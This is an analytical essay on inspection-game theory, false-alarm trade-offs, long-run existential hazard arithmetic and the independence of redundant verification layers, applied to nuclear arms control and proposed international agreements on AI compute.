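Deterrence is less complete when inspectors have to ration their visits. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem in 1962, with a ban on nuclear tests as one possible application. In his model, an inspector can make a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspected state sees each visit and chooses when to cheat, if at all. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this model.

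Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two periods, and the state gains 1 from cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught. A predictable visit would be useless, because the state would cheat in the other period. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3, and the state cheats in that period with probability 1/3. A state that waits can cheat without risk in the second period if the visit has already happened, and does so; otherwise it complies. The state therefore cheats successfully with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and complies throughout with probability 4/9. If it loses 10 instead of 1 when caught, the probability of successful cheating falls from 44% to 15%.

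Michael Maschler found in 1966 that inspectors can do better by publicly committing to a random schedule. If the inspector is certain to follow it, the state gains nothing by cheating while a visit remains, so it complies until the last visit is over. In the two-period example, this commitment lowers the chance that the state ever cheats from 5/9 to 1/3. All the remaining cheating happens because the state knows that no more visits are coming, so a regime meant to last should never let a state know this.

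False alarms can also keep some cheating going. Avenhaus considers an inspector who may either verify or stay at home, and for whom a false alarm is costly. If the state always complied, verifying would produce nothing except false alarms, and the inspector would rather stay at home. But then the state would rather cheat. Let α be the chance that checking a compliant state produces a false alarm, E the cost of that alarm to the inspector, and V what the inspector gains by catching a violation instead of missing it. In equilibrium, the odds of compliance against cheating are

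V × (1 − m) to E × α.

Suppose that V is ten times E, the miss rate is 10% and the false alarm rate α is 5%. The odds against cheating are then 180 to 1, so the state cheats about 0.55% of the time. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers this only to 0.50%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1% lowers it to 0.11%. These odds do not depend on the punishment P. In this game, heavier punishment leads the inspector to verify less often, and the state cheats as often as before.

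These equilibria are more useful as warnings than as estimates of the attempt rate. Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

The result about false alarms also assumes that inspectors can choose not to inspect. Avenhaus shows that the state complies if the inspector always verifies and credibly announces a suitable false alarm rate in advance. International inspectors are closer to this case, because states agree on how often the IAEA inspects and fund the inspections.

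Better detection may also change how states cheat. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, distinguish states that hide a weapons programme from those that "sprint", racing openly for a bomb. They expect that a sudden improvement in detection could push a hiding state to pause, give up or sprint. A sprint is an open breach and may end the agreement, so an improvement that lowers the attempt rate *a* could raise the chance of collapse *k*.

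### Misses against false alarms

Inspectors can always lower the miss rate by reacting to weaker evidence, but they will then accuse more innocent parties. At a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid, the measured stock never quite matches the records, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm.

For a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% (one standard deviation). If the plant's accounts for a period cover 800 kg of plutonium, the error is 8 kg, the same as a significant quantity. A state could take enough for a bomb and the gap would look like an ordinary error. If errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors face these choices:

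| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 61% | 90% |

The IAEA's 2001 glossary puts the false alarm probability at 5% or less, and its 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. At either level, this test falls far short of 90% detection. To reach 90% detection with 5% false alarms, inspectors would have to reduce the error to about 2.7 kg, by using better instruments or closing the accounts after smaller amounts of material. They could also rely on other evidence, such as seals and cameras.

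Most statistical tests in science use a conventional false alarm rate, and false alarms have little consequence. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that this practice does not suit nuclear inspections, because a false alarm can have serious consequences for both the inspectors and the state. The choice of threshold should therefore take both parties' losses into account.

Only a small fraction of these alarms should count towards f, since inspectors can measure again, ask for records and visit the plant. Suppose they close the accounts of 100 plants once a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, or about five false alarms a year. If follow-up work clears all but one in 250, a serious false accusation occurs once every fifty years on average, so f is 0.02. Careful follow-up lets inspectors use a sensitive test without accusing many innocent states, but it also gives a guilty state time to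 finish.

### Dangers that the rules leave out

Even if every party complied perfectly, u would remain, because a state can obey a treaty's limits and still be dangerous. Treaties between the United States and Russia mainly limited deployed nuclear weapons, which are those ready for launch. As Baker explains, a warhead in a warehouse with no quick means of launch would not count as deployed.

Proposed agreements on artificial intelligence have a similar problem. One common proposal would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, which inspectors can hope to measure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this limit as a stand-in for a rule about dangerous systems, which would be much harder to write. They list better algorithms among the main difficulties. If developers learn to match a banned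 system's capabilities with a tenth of the computing power, they can build an equally capable system legally, below the limit.

Negotiators may also leave a danger out of a treaty because they can't agree on how to check it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that five years of serious effort could make rules for computing in data centres verifiable. For AI-enabled weapons they expect only limited verification even then, partly because states would be reluctant to let rivals examine them. A treaty could therefore verify data centres very well and still have a large u from weapons.

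Better inspections don't reduce u unless the parties also widen the rules. u is hard to estimate because it includes dangers that nobody has thought of, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real agreement. Suppose someone begins a serious covert violation once every twenty years, inspectors miss one in ten, and one missed violation in fifty leads to existential catastrophe. The hazard from missed violations is

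0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01% a year.

Suppose a serious false alarm also occurs every fifty years and has a one-in-400 chance of escalating into a catastrophe. This adds 0.02 × 0.0025, or 0.005% a year. If dangers the rules don't cover add another 0.005%, the total residual hazard is 0.02% a year, or one chance in 5,000.

At that rate, humanity has a 98% chance of surviving a century and an 82% chance of surviving a thousand years, leaving aside collapse and every danger unrelated to the agreement. The regime therefore fails the standard of a 90% chance of surviving a thousand years. With perfect detection it would barely meet the standard, because false alarms and uncovered dangers would still add up to 0.01% a year and the standard allows about 0.0105%. That leaves almost no room for collapse or natural disasters.

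Doubling any one of the attempt rate, the miss rate or the chance that a missed violation ends in catastrophe raises the total from 0.02% to 0.03%. The effect is the same for all three because the formula multiplies them. Doubling any other input raises the total to 0.025%. We are much less sure of some inputs than of others, so the table varies one input at a time over a range that someone might reasonably defend.

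| Input | Example | Range | Total yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (a) | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 | 0.012% to 0.06% |
| Miss rate (m) | 10% | 1% to 50% | 0.011% to 0.06% |
| Chance that a missed violation ends in catastrophe (c) | 2% | 0.1% to 50% | 0.0105% to 0.26% |
| Serious false alarms per year (f) | 0.02 | 0.005 to 0.1 | 0.016% to 0.04% |
| Chance that one escalates (e) | 0.25% | 0.025% to 2.5% | 0.0155% to 0.065% |
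| Uncovered dangers per year (u) | 0.005% | 0.0005% to 0.05% | 0.0155% to 0.065% |

The total hazard is most sensitive to c, the chance that a missed violation ends in catastrophe. Inspectors can do almost nothing to change c, because it depends mainly on what the agreement forbids. A state that secretly built a few nuclear warheads might simply keep them, as the nine nuclear states have kept theirs, and c could be well below 2%. If the agreement forbids something that could kill everyone as soon as someone completes it, c is close to 1. The total hazard in the example would then be 0.51% a year, and the chance of surviving a century only 60%. To bring the hazard from missed violations back to 0.01% a year, inspectors would have to miss no more than one violation in 500. The IAEA's 90% target may therefore be adequate for an agreement on nuclear warheads but far too low for one on something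 that could kill everyone.

The miss rate, which inspectors can influence, matters more than the table shows, because the table holds the attempt rate fixed. If attempts instead rise and fall in proportion to the miss rate, doubling the miss rate to 20% raises the total to 0.05% rather than 0.03%, and halving it to 5% lowers the total to 0.0125% rather than 0.015%.

Uncertainty about breakout times affects the total in the same way. If detection takes 2 years on average and breakout takes 10, the total is about 0.011% when breakout always takes 10 years, and about 0.027% when both times are exponentially distributed.

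The example also shows how to weigh misses against false alarms. If the attempt rate does not change, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5% lowers the yearly risk by 0.005 percentage points, and doubling the number of serious false alarms raises it by the same amount. A more sensitive test that halves the miss rate is therefore worth adopting only if it adds less than one serious false alarm every fifty years. If attempts also halve, the risk from misses falls by 0.0075 percentage points, and the test would be worth adopting even if it added somewhat more false alarms.

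Multiplying averages can understate the hazard, because several inputs are likely to get worse at once. When relations are hostile, states have more reason to cheat and are more likely to use what they have built. Suppose half of all years are calm, with 0.02 attempts a year and a 1% chance that a missed violation ends in catastrophe, and the other half are tense, with 0.08 attempts a year and a 3% chance. The averages are still 0.05 and 2%, as in the example. But with a miss rate of 10% throughout, the average hazard from missed violations is 0.013% a year instead of 0.01%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the tense years.

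## How fast the remaining risk must fall

If the residual hazard stayed at 0.02% a year, the total in the illustrative calculation, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving a thousand years and no chance of surviving for ever. But the hazard may fall as inspectors learn and instruments improve. If it falls fast enough, humanity has a real chance of surviving for ever, even though no year is completely safe.

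### When the yearly risks have a finite sum

If every yearly hazard is below one, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum of the hazards is finite.

The chance of surviving a year with hazard h is 1 − h, which is at most e^(−h). The chance of surviving T years is the product of these yearly chances, so it is at most e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards up to year T. If H grows without limit as T increases, the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

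If the yearly hazards have a finite sum, then after some year N the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after year N can't exceed that sum, so anyone who reaches year N has at least an even chance of surviving for ever. The chance of reaching year N is above zero, because it is the product of a finite number of yearly survival chances, each above zero. The overall chance of surviving for ever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero too.

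The proviso is there because a single year with a hazard of one would kill everybody while adding only one to the sum.

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies this reasoning to anything that can be lost for good, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. He calls a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if it leaves some chance of lasting for ever. Statisticians often rule this out by assuming, as in the classical survival analysis summarised in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), that the chance of survival tends to zero. That is sensible for patients and light bulbs, but for humanity it would assume away the possibility we want to assess.

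Every path in the table starts at 10% in the first year, which is unrealistically high but makes the differences between rates of decline easy to see.

| Hazard in year t | Survival to year 1,000 | To year 1,000,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (constant) | practically zero | practically zero | zero |
| 0.1/t | 47% | 24% | zero |
| 0.1/t² | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.1 × 0.8^(t−1) | 60% | 60% | 60% |

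On the 0.1/t path, the hazard falls to one in 10,000 by year 1,000 and one in ten million by year 1,000,000. But the cumulative hazard grows without limit, because every tenfold increase in time, such as from year 10 to 100 or from year 100 to 1,000, adds about 0.23. The chance of survival roughly halves each time the horizon becomes a thousand times longer.

Falling risk is therefore not enough by itself, which writers on the subject sometimes miss. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, explains Ord's term "existential security", a place where existential risk is low and stays low. He says it requires a yearly risk that either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. But the 0.1/t path trends downwards indefinitely and still ends in catastrophe. Aird's one-sentence definition is better because it describes a state in which the total existential risk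 across all time is low.

The difference between the two failing paths still matters, even though a constant hazard and a hazard of 0.1/t add up to the same infinity in ordinary mathematics. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, proposes a finer arithmetic in which an endless sum of ones equals an infinite number ω, while the integral of 1/x equals only the logarithm of ω. This fits the intuition that a slowly shrinking danger is much better than a constant one. The starting hazard also matters. A hazard of 0.02%/t leaves a 99.7% chance of surviving a million years, although the chance of surviving forever is still zero.

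Around year 100, the hazard is falling by about 1% a year on the 0.1/t path and about 2% a year on the 0.1/t² path. Around year 1,000, the figures are 0.1% and 0.2%. The hazards have an infinite sum if the fraction by which they fall in year t never exceeds 1/t, and a finite sum if that fraction stays above 1/t by some fixed proportion, even at 1.1/t. A lasting exit is therefore possible even if the percentage fall keeps shrinking.

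The hazard summed over all future years can be finite but still large. Eubanks measures this sum in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole future. If the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t^1.01, only just faster than 1/t, there are about 101 years at risk. With a starting hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving for ever is then a little over one in three.

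### Garwin's 5%

Garwin gave his example at a discussion of nuclear deterrence at Columbia University's law school, which Harper's magazine printed as *Is There A Way Out?* (1985). He was answering people who thought nuclear war inevitable. Suppose that the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year, he said, and that each year we manage to reduce it to 80% of what it was the year before. The yearly hazards are then 1%, 0.8%, 0.64%, 0.512% and so on, and their sum is

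0.01 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05.

The exact probability of a future nuclear war is 4.9%, which Garwin rounded to 5%. In Eubanks's terms, this is five years at risk. Two-thirds of the total danger comes in the first five years and nearly nine-tenths in the first ten.

The political scientist Joseph Nye quotes this calculation with approval. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) thinks that we can live moral lives with a 5% probability. When he sets out the opposing case, that nuclear war is only a matter of time, he notes that the risk would never reach zero even if we halved it every year. That is true, but it doesn't make war inevitable, because the total risk for all time would be at most double this year's. Nye also writes that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after eight thousand years. Eight thousand years contain 200 such periods, so the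 correct figure is 87%.

Four years after Garwin's remark, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) analysed the general problem in *The Probability of Nuclear War*, assuming a starting probability of war and a factor by which it shrinks each year. They proved that if the factor is constant, the probability that war ever happens is below one, whatever the starting probability. The eventual probability is one if there is no reduction, or if the proportion removed each year itself shrinks at a constant rate. They also derived upper and lower limits for the eventual probability, and their numerical examples showed how much it depends on the reduction factor.

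The case of shrinking reductions is the least obvious. Suppose the hazard again starts at 1% and the first cut is 20%, as in Garwin's example, but each later cut is only nine-tenths as large as the one before: 18%, 16.2%, 14.6% and so on. The hazard falls every year but never goes below 0.12%. This follows from the same theorem, applied this time to the hazard itself. The proportional cuts have a finite sum, so together they leave a fixed part of the hazard in place. With this risk floor, the chance of surviving a thousand years is below 30%.

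Some later writers have drawn a stronger conclusion than the mathematics supports. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support of the claim that an event is almost certain to happen eventually if it has any chance at all of happening within a limited time. This is wrong as a general statement, because if the yearly probability keeps falling by a constant factor, the total probability stays below one. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* makes the more careful claim that catastrophe is nearly certain if the yearly likelihood does not decrease. Rendall also makes a more modest practical claim, that nuclear war is on the way "barring major change". Garwin's example doesn't refute that claim, because a 20% reduction every year would be a major change.

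Such a fall also doesn't seem to have happened. If the yearly risk had been 1% in 1985 and had fallen by 20% a year, it would have been about one in 385,000 by 2022. Rendall thinks it is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, rejects one in a million as far too optimistic given the known near misses. Garwin later told Congress that the risk was between 10% and 20% a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This suggests he didn't think the danger had almost disappeared, though it doesn't mean he thought the risk of nuclear war had risen tenfold, because the figure appears to cover any use of a nuclear weapon.

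Deterrence may have a deeper reason for being unable to follow Garwin's path. Robert Johansen, another participant in the Harper's discussion, argued that deterrence must have some probability of failing in the long run, or it would cease to deter. Nye accepts a version of this argument. He thinks a threat works only if there is some chance that someone will carry it out, though the chance need not be high. If they are right, the risk of keeping peace by deterrence cannot fall below some minimum above zero. Verification does not depend on a chance of disaster in the same way. Inspectors deter cheating by being likely to catch it, and this works better as the miss rate approaches zero. The remaining difficulty is keeping inspectors diligent when they hardly ever find anything.

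### The decline needed for a given lifetime risk

Garwin chose a rate of decline and worked out the lifetime risk. The designers of a verification regime would want to do the reverse. Let the hazard start at h₀ and fall by a fixed fraction d every year. The cumulative hazard over all time is h₀/d, so the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 1 − e^(−h₀/d). To keep this chance at or below some limit ε, we need

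h₀/d ≤ ln(1/(1 − ε)), or d ≥ h₀ / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

When the acceptable lifetime risk ε is small, the logarithm is close to ε, so the required decline is roughly the starting hazard divided by ε. The table gives the required decline per year for three starting hazards. The middle one is Ord's one-in-six risk for the period to 2100, spread evenly over the years.

| Starting hazard per year | Lifetime risk of 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
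|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 9.5% | 19.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.23% | 0.33% | 2.2% | 4.5% | 23% |
| 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.19% | 0.39% | 2.0% |

For a lifetime risk of 10%, a hazard that starts at 1% a year must halve about every seven years, a pace of improvement that hardly any public institution has sustained for long. A hazard that starts at 0.02% a year needs to halve only about every 365 years, which is slow enough that generations of inspectors might not notice any progress during their careers.

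Most of the benefit of a good agreement may therefore come on the day it takes effect. An agreement that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.02% makes the later task fifty times easier. For the same reason, delay adds much more risk when the hazard is high. Ten years at 1% use up nearly all of a 10% lifetime limit, whereas ten years at 0.02% use up about a fiftieth of it.

### Improvement in steps

Real agreements reduce risk in occasional steps, not by a fixed percentage each year. Governments sign a protocol or install a new kind of sensor, the hazard drops, and then little changes for decades. Garwin's own proposals took this form. He wanted the United States to send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile twenty metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothball half its strategic bombers. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent.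 This might have been an excellent step, but for his arithmetic to hold, somebody would have had to find another way to halve the risk about every three years, indefinitely.

If the hazard stays level for L years, then falls to a fraction r of its former value, then stays level for another L years, and so on, its total is

h₀ × L × (1 + r + r² + …) = h₀L/(1 − r).

If the annual risk starts at 0.02% and halves every fifty years, the yearly risks add up to 2%, which leaves a 98% chance of surviving forever. A smooth decline with the same halving time raises that chance to 98.6%, because part of each reduction comes before the fifty years are up.

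The time between reductions in risk matters as much as their size. Improvements may become harder to find, so that the first halving takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. Humanity then spends 50 years at an annual hazard of 0.02%, 100 years at 0.01%, 200 years at 0.005% and so on. Each period adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and there are infinitely many periods, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. This is a stepped version of the 1/t path. If each wait is twice as long as the last, each step must cut the hazard by more than half for the chance of surviving for ever to be above zero. Cuts of 60% would make that chance 95%.

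Once improvement stops, the annual risk stays at the last level it reached. For example, if the risk starts at 0.02% a year, falls by 2% a year for a century and then stays at about one in 38,000 a year, the chance of survival is 97% over a thousand years, 76% over ten thousand and 7% over a hundred thousand. If improvement continues for a second century, the chance of surviving a hundred thousand years rises to 70%.

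Improvements can also be reversed. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency* (2025), by November 2025 no treaty limited the two countries' strategic weapons and nobody had a plan for a new limit.

A single relapse need not add much to the cumulative hazard, but regular relapses have the same long-run effect as a floor under the annual hazard. If a verification regime lapses for ten years in every century, with a hazard of 0.2% a year during each lapse, every lapse adds 0.02 to the cumulative hazard, as much as a century at 0.02% a year. However well inspections work in the other ninety years, humanity is no safer in the long run than if the hazard had stayed at 0.02% a year.

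### Four paths from the same start

The next table applies these ideas to the illustrative regime. All four paths begin at 0.02% a year.

| Path | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 98% | 90% | 82% | 13.5% | zero |
| Falling 2% a year | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Three-quarters falling 2% a year, one quarter fixed | 99% | 97% | 94% | 60% | zero |
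| Rising 1% a year | 97% | 6% | zero | zero | zero |

After a century, the chances of survival on the four paths differ by less than three percentage points, so someone who lived through a century without a catastrophe could not tell from that which path they were on. After five centuries, the path with rising risk has almost certainly ended in disaster, while the chance of survival on each of the other three is still at least 90%.

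The third path is probably the most realistic of the hopeful ones. Its fixed quarter represents the dangers outside the agreement's rules, which inspectors cannot reduce. For the first few decades, the third path looks almost as good as the second. After about 54 years, the fixed quarter accounts for most of the remaining hazard, and further progress by the inspectors has less and less effect. To move from the third path to the second, the parties would have to keep extending the rules to new dangers as well as enforcing the existing rules.

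The fourth path could arise if evasion methods improve faster than detection methods. A 1% annual rise in the hazard is too small to notice from one year to the next, but it multiplies the hazard by 2.7 in one century and by about 145 in five.

### Does anything improve for ever?

A safe infinite future seems to require an institution that keeps improving without limit, and an obvious objection is that no institution in history has done so. Eubanks gives this objection some support by arguing that anything unable to copy itself can survive indefinitely only if it keeps getting better at predicting its surroundings. He illustrates this with a game in which a player gains a year of life by acting on a safe turn and dies by acting on a deadly one. In one version, the odd-numbered turns look reliably safe, but the odd multiples of 999 are deadly. A player who has learned the simple rule does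 very well for 998 turns and dies on the 999th. Similarly, a verification regime's excellent record against known ways of cheating does not protect it against a method that nobody has tried.

One reply is that the improvement could come from outside the inspectorate. *What is existential security?* suggests two sources. First, work done now, such as building institutions to study and manage existential risk, also reduces the risk in later periods, so a constant effort could produce a falling hazard. Second, there may be only a limited number of new dangers for humanity to create, in which case later centuries would bring fewer of them. The second idea is more promising because it does not require anyone to keep improving. But even if new dangers stopped arriving, the hazard from existing ones would still have to fall.

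A comment on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests a third source, money. As people get richer, they will probably spend more on safety, until further safety costs more than it is worth. This could keep reducing risk for a long time even with poor returns. If spending on safety grows by 2% a year and each doubling cuts the hazard by only 10%, the hazard falls by 0.3% a year. Starting from 0.02%, that would leave a 94% chance of surviving forever if the growth never stopped. But the growth would have to stop, because 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply spending by about 10^86, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

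Every other part of the hazard would also have to shrink, including the risk that the agreement collapses. Sensors that improve for several centuries are more plausible than a treaty whose chance of collapse falls steadily through every change of government, and I know of no historical example of such a treaty.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that verification alone could make humanity safe forever. It is much weaker against claims about long but finite periods, because improvement has to last for only a small part of the period it protects. Suppose the total hazard again starts at 0.02% a year and falls by 2% a year until progress stops for good. For a 90% chance of survival, the improvement must last 33 years if the period is a thousand years, 150 years if it is ten thousand, and about 380 years if it is a million.

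These durations grow slowly because each additional century of improvement divides the remaining hazard by about 7.5. Thirty-three years is about one inspector's career, and some institutions have lasted 380 years, though few have improved throughout. The million-year figure leaves out natural catastrophes, which, if Ord's estimate is right, would by then be about ten times as likely each year as a failure of the regime.

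## What redundant layers of verification can and cannot do

Inspectors can lower the miss rate without improving any instrument by checking for the same violation in several different ways. The family with the painting could keep its alarm and also hire a night watchman, so that a burglar would have to get past both.

Suppose each layer of verification misses 30% of violations, three times what the IAEA's 90% target allows. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by another, the chance that n layers all miss a violation is 0.3^n. Two layers miss 9%, four miss 0.8% and six miss 0.07%, or about one violation in 1,400. In the illustrative calculation, an agreement on something that could kill everyone needed a miss rate of one in 500 or lower, which six such layers would achieve.

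### How many layers a long future needs

In the illustrative regime, covert violations would have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe if nobody looked for them (0.05 attempts per year, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe). If A is this yearly probability and m is the miss rate of each layer, the yearly hazard from violations missed by n independent layers is A × m^n.

For the total over all future years to be finite, it is enough that the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t^s, where t is the year and s is any fixed number above 1. Setting m^n equal to 1/t^s and taking logarithms gives the number of layers needed in year t:

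n(t) = s × ln t / ln(1/m).

The number of layers therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of time. With a miss rate of 30% and s just above 1, inspectors need about two more layers each time the regime's age grows tenfold.

For example, inspectors could use one layer for ten years, two for the next thirty, three for the next ninety, and so on, with each stage three times as long as the last. Each new layer cuts the hazard to 30% of its previous level, so each stage adds 0.9 times as much risk as the one before. The first stage adds 0.3% (ten years at 0.03% a year), and the total for all time is 0.3%/(1 − 0.9), or 3%. Inspectors would need no more than twelve layers in the first 2.7 million years.

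Redundant verification only requires someone to invent a different sensor every so often, not a better one. But it depends completely on the layers being independent.

### Misses with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several layers at once. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in flight. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, each with its own pumps and fluid, and engine fragments disabled all three.

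Suppose each layer still misses 30% of violations, but 5% of those misses have a cause that all the layers share. Then every layer misses the same 1.5% of violations (5% of 30%), no matter how many layers there are.

| Layers | Miss rate if independent | Miss rate if 5% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.81% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 0.073% | 1.56% |
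| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.50% |

The shared cause hardly matters with two layers, but with six it makes the overall miss rate about 21 times what it would be if the layers missed independently. Adding four more layers lowers the rate only from 1.56% to 1.50%. Halving the proportion of misses that come from the shared cause, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the six-layer miss rate to 0.82%, which is lower than extra layers alone could bring it.

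How much shared misses matter depends on what the agreement forbids. In the illustrative regime, they create a risk floor of 0.0015% a year, which alone would leave a 98.5% chance of surviving a thousand years but only a 22% chance of surviving a hundred thousand. If the agreement instead forbade something so dangerous that every missed violation killed everyone, six independent layers would leave a 96% chance of surviving a thousand years, but that chance would fall to 46% if 5% of misses were shared.

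### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students write 27 versions of one program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine.

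The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and they were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted, with a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a much-tested reference program.

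Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, compared with an expected count below one, and eight failed together on two tests.

Different training didn't prevent the programs from failing together. One program written at Virginia failed 2,297 times and one written at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer with limited precision. When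 Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

The second program was still well worth having. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a program chosen at random failed on about 700 tests in a million, while two chosen at random both failed on about 13. Adding the second program therefore reduced failures 54-fold, though the reduction would have been nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. A third program reduced joint failures by only about another factor of twelve.

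The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the result holds for all software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, but Knight and Leveson call those criticisms inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. If one model writes all the versions, though, they may well share more faults than the 27 students' versions did.

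### Violations that are hard for every layer

One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody, so people make mistakes in the same places even without any contact. Layers of verification can likewise fail together even if they share no equipment or staff, because some violations are better hidden than others.

Suppose 90% of violations are clumsy and 10% are expert, and each layer misses 25% of the clumsy ones and 75% of the expert ones. Each layer still misses 30% on average. If the layers fail independently within each group, six layers together miss 0.02% of the clumsy violations and 18% of the expert ones. That is 1.8% of all violations, about 25 times the figure for full independence.

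More layers keep helping in this case, but slowly, because each new one catches only a quarter of the remaining expert violations. The total risk can still be finite if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of time, but this takes about eight new layers, instead of two, for each tenfold increase in the regime's age.

The overall miss rate of 1.8% is also too low, since a government considering whether to cheat can choose to do it well. If all the violations were expert, the miss rate would be 18%. Knight and Leveson used random test cases, but a cheater would choose its cases deliberately. If a verification regime had relied on the eight programs that failed together on one of those two tests, an adversary who found that input could have used it every time.

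### The weakest task

A cheater can also choose what to cheat on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that

- declared computing work really happened as declared
- the declared models, data and code obey the rules
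- known data centres do no large undeclared work
- nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of AI chips, that could be used for violations.

A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks, so the miss rate that matters is that of the weakest check, as with nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues add that a violator might also combine small violations of several kinds.

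The miss rates of independent layers multiply only within a task, so the total number of safeguards in a regime is a poor guide to its strength. Suppose each layer has a 30% miss rate, and six layers cover each of the first three tasks but only two cover the fourth, hidden data centres. The miss rate is then 0.07% for each of the first three tasks and 9% for the fourth. The regime's miss rate is that of its weakest task, 9%. Adding a seventh layer to any of the first three tasks would not lower it, but adding a third layer to the fourth would cut it to 2.7%.

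### How independent are RAND's six layers?

For these four tasks, Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers:

- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips have done
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use, combined with partial re-runs of the declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
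- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods, one for each task, so that a fully working layer could verify compliance without the others. But a single cause could still make several layers fail together. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities requires their failures to be statistically independent, which this definition does not ensure.

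Several weaknesses that Baker and colleagues discuss affect more than one layer. The three technical layers all need secure hardware and software, possibly from suppliers that the inspectors don't trust. Inspectors might want to re-run a declared computation on the same type of chip that the inspected state uses. A hidden flaw in that chip could then defeat both the on-chip records and the re-run. Inspectors could reduce this danger by also converting the code to run on different hardware. If a violator could train a model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, all three technical layers might fail, because they monitor specialised AI chips.

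A small, loyal and closely watched group could defeat all three layers that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies. Large AI projects currently involve too many people for this to be easy. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. As AI takes over more of the work, a violator will need fewer accomplices, and all three layers will weaken together.

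Overlap between layers is a particular problem when looking for hidden data centres. The on-chip method for this task is a chip that refuses to run forbidden work. But inspectors must first find the chip factories, and perhaps older data centres, to make sure that the relevant chips have this feature. They would probably use human sources and satellite images, which other layers also rely on. Baker and colleagues therefore call the on-chip method only partly redundant with the other layers. The IAEA's earlier failures to find undeclared nuclear facilities are another reason to expect verification to be weak here.

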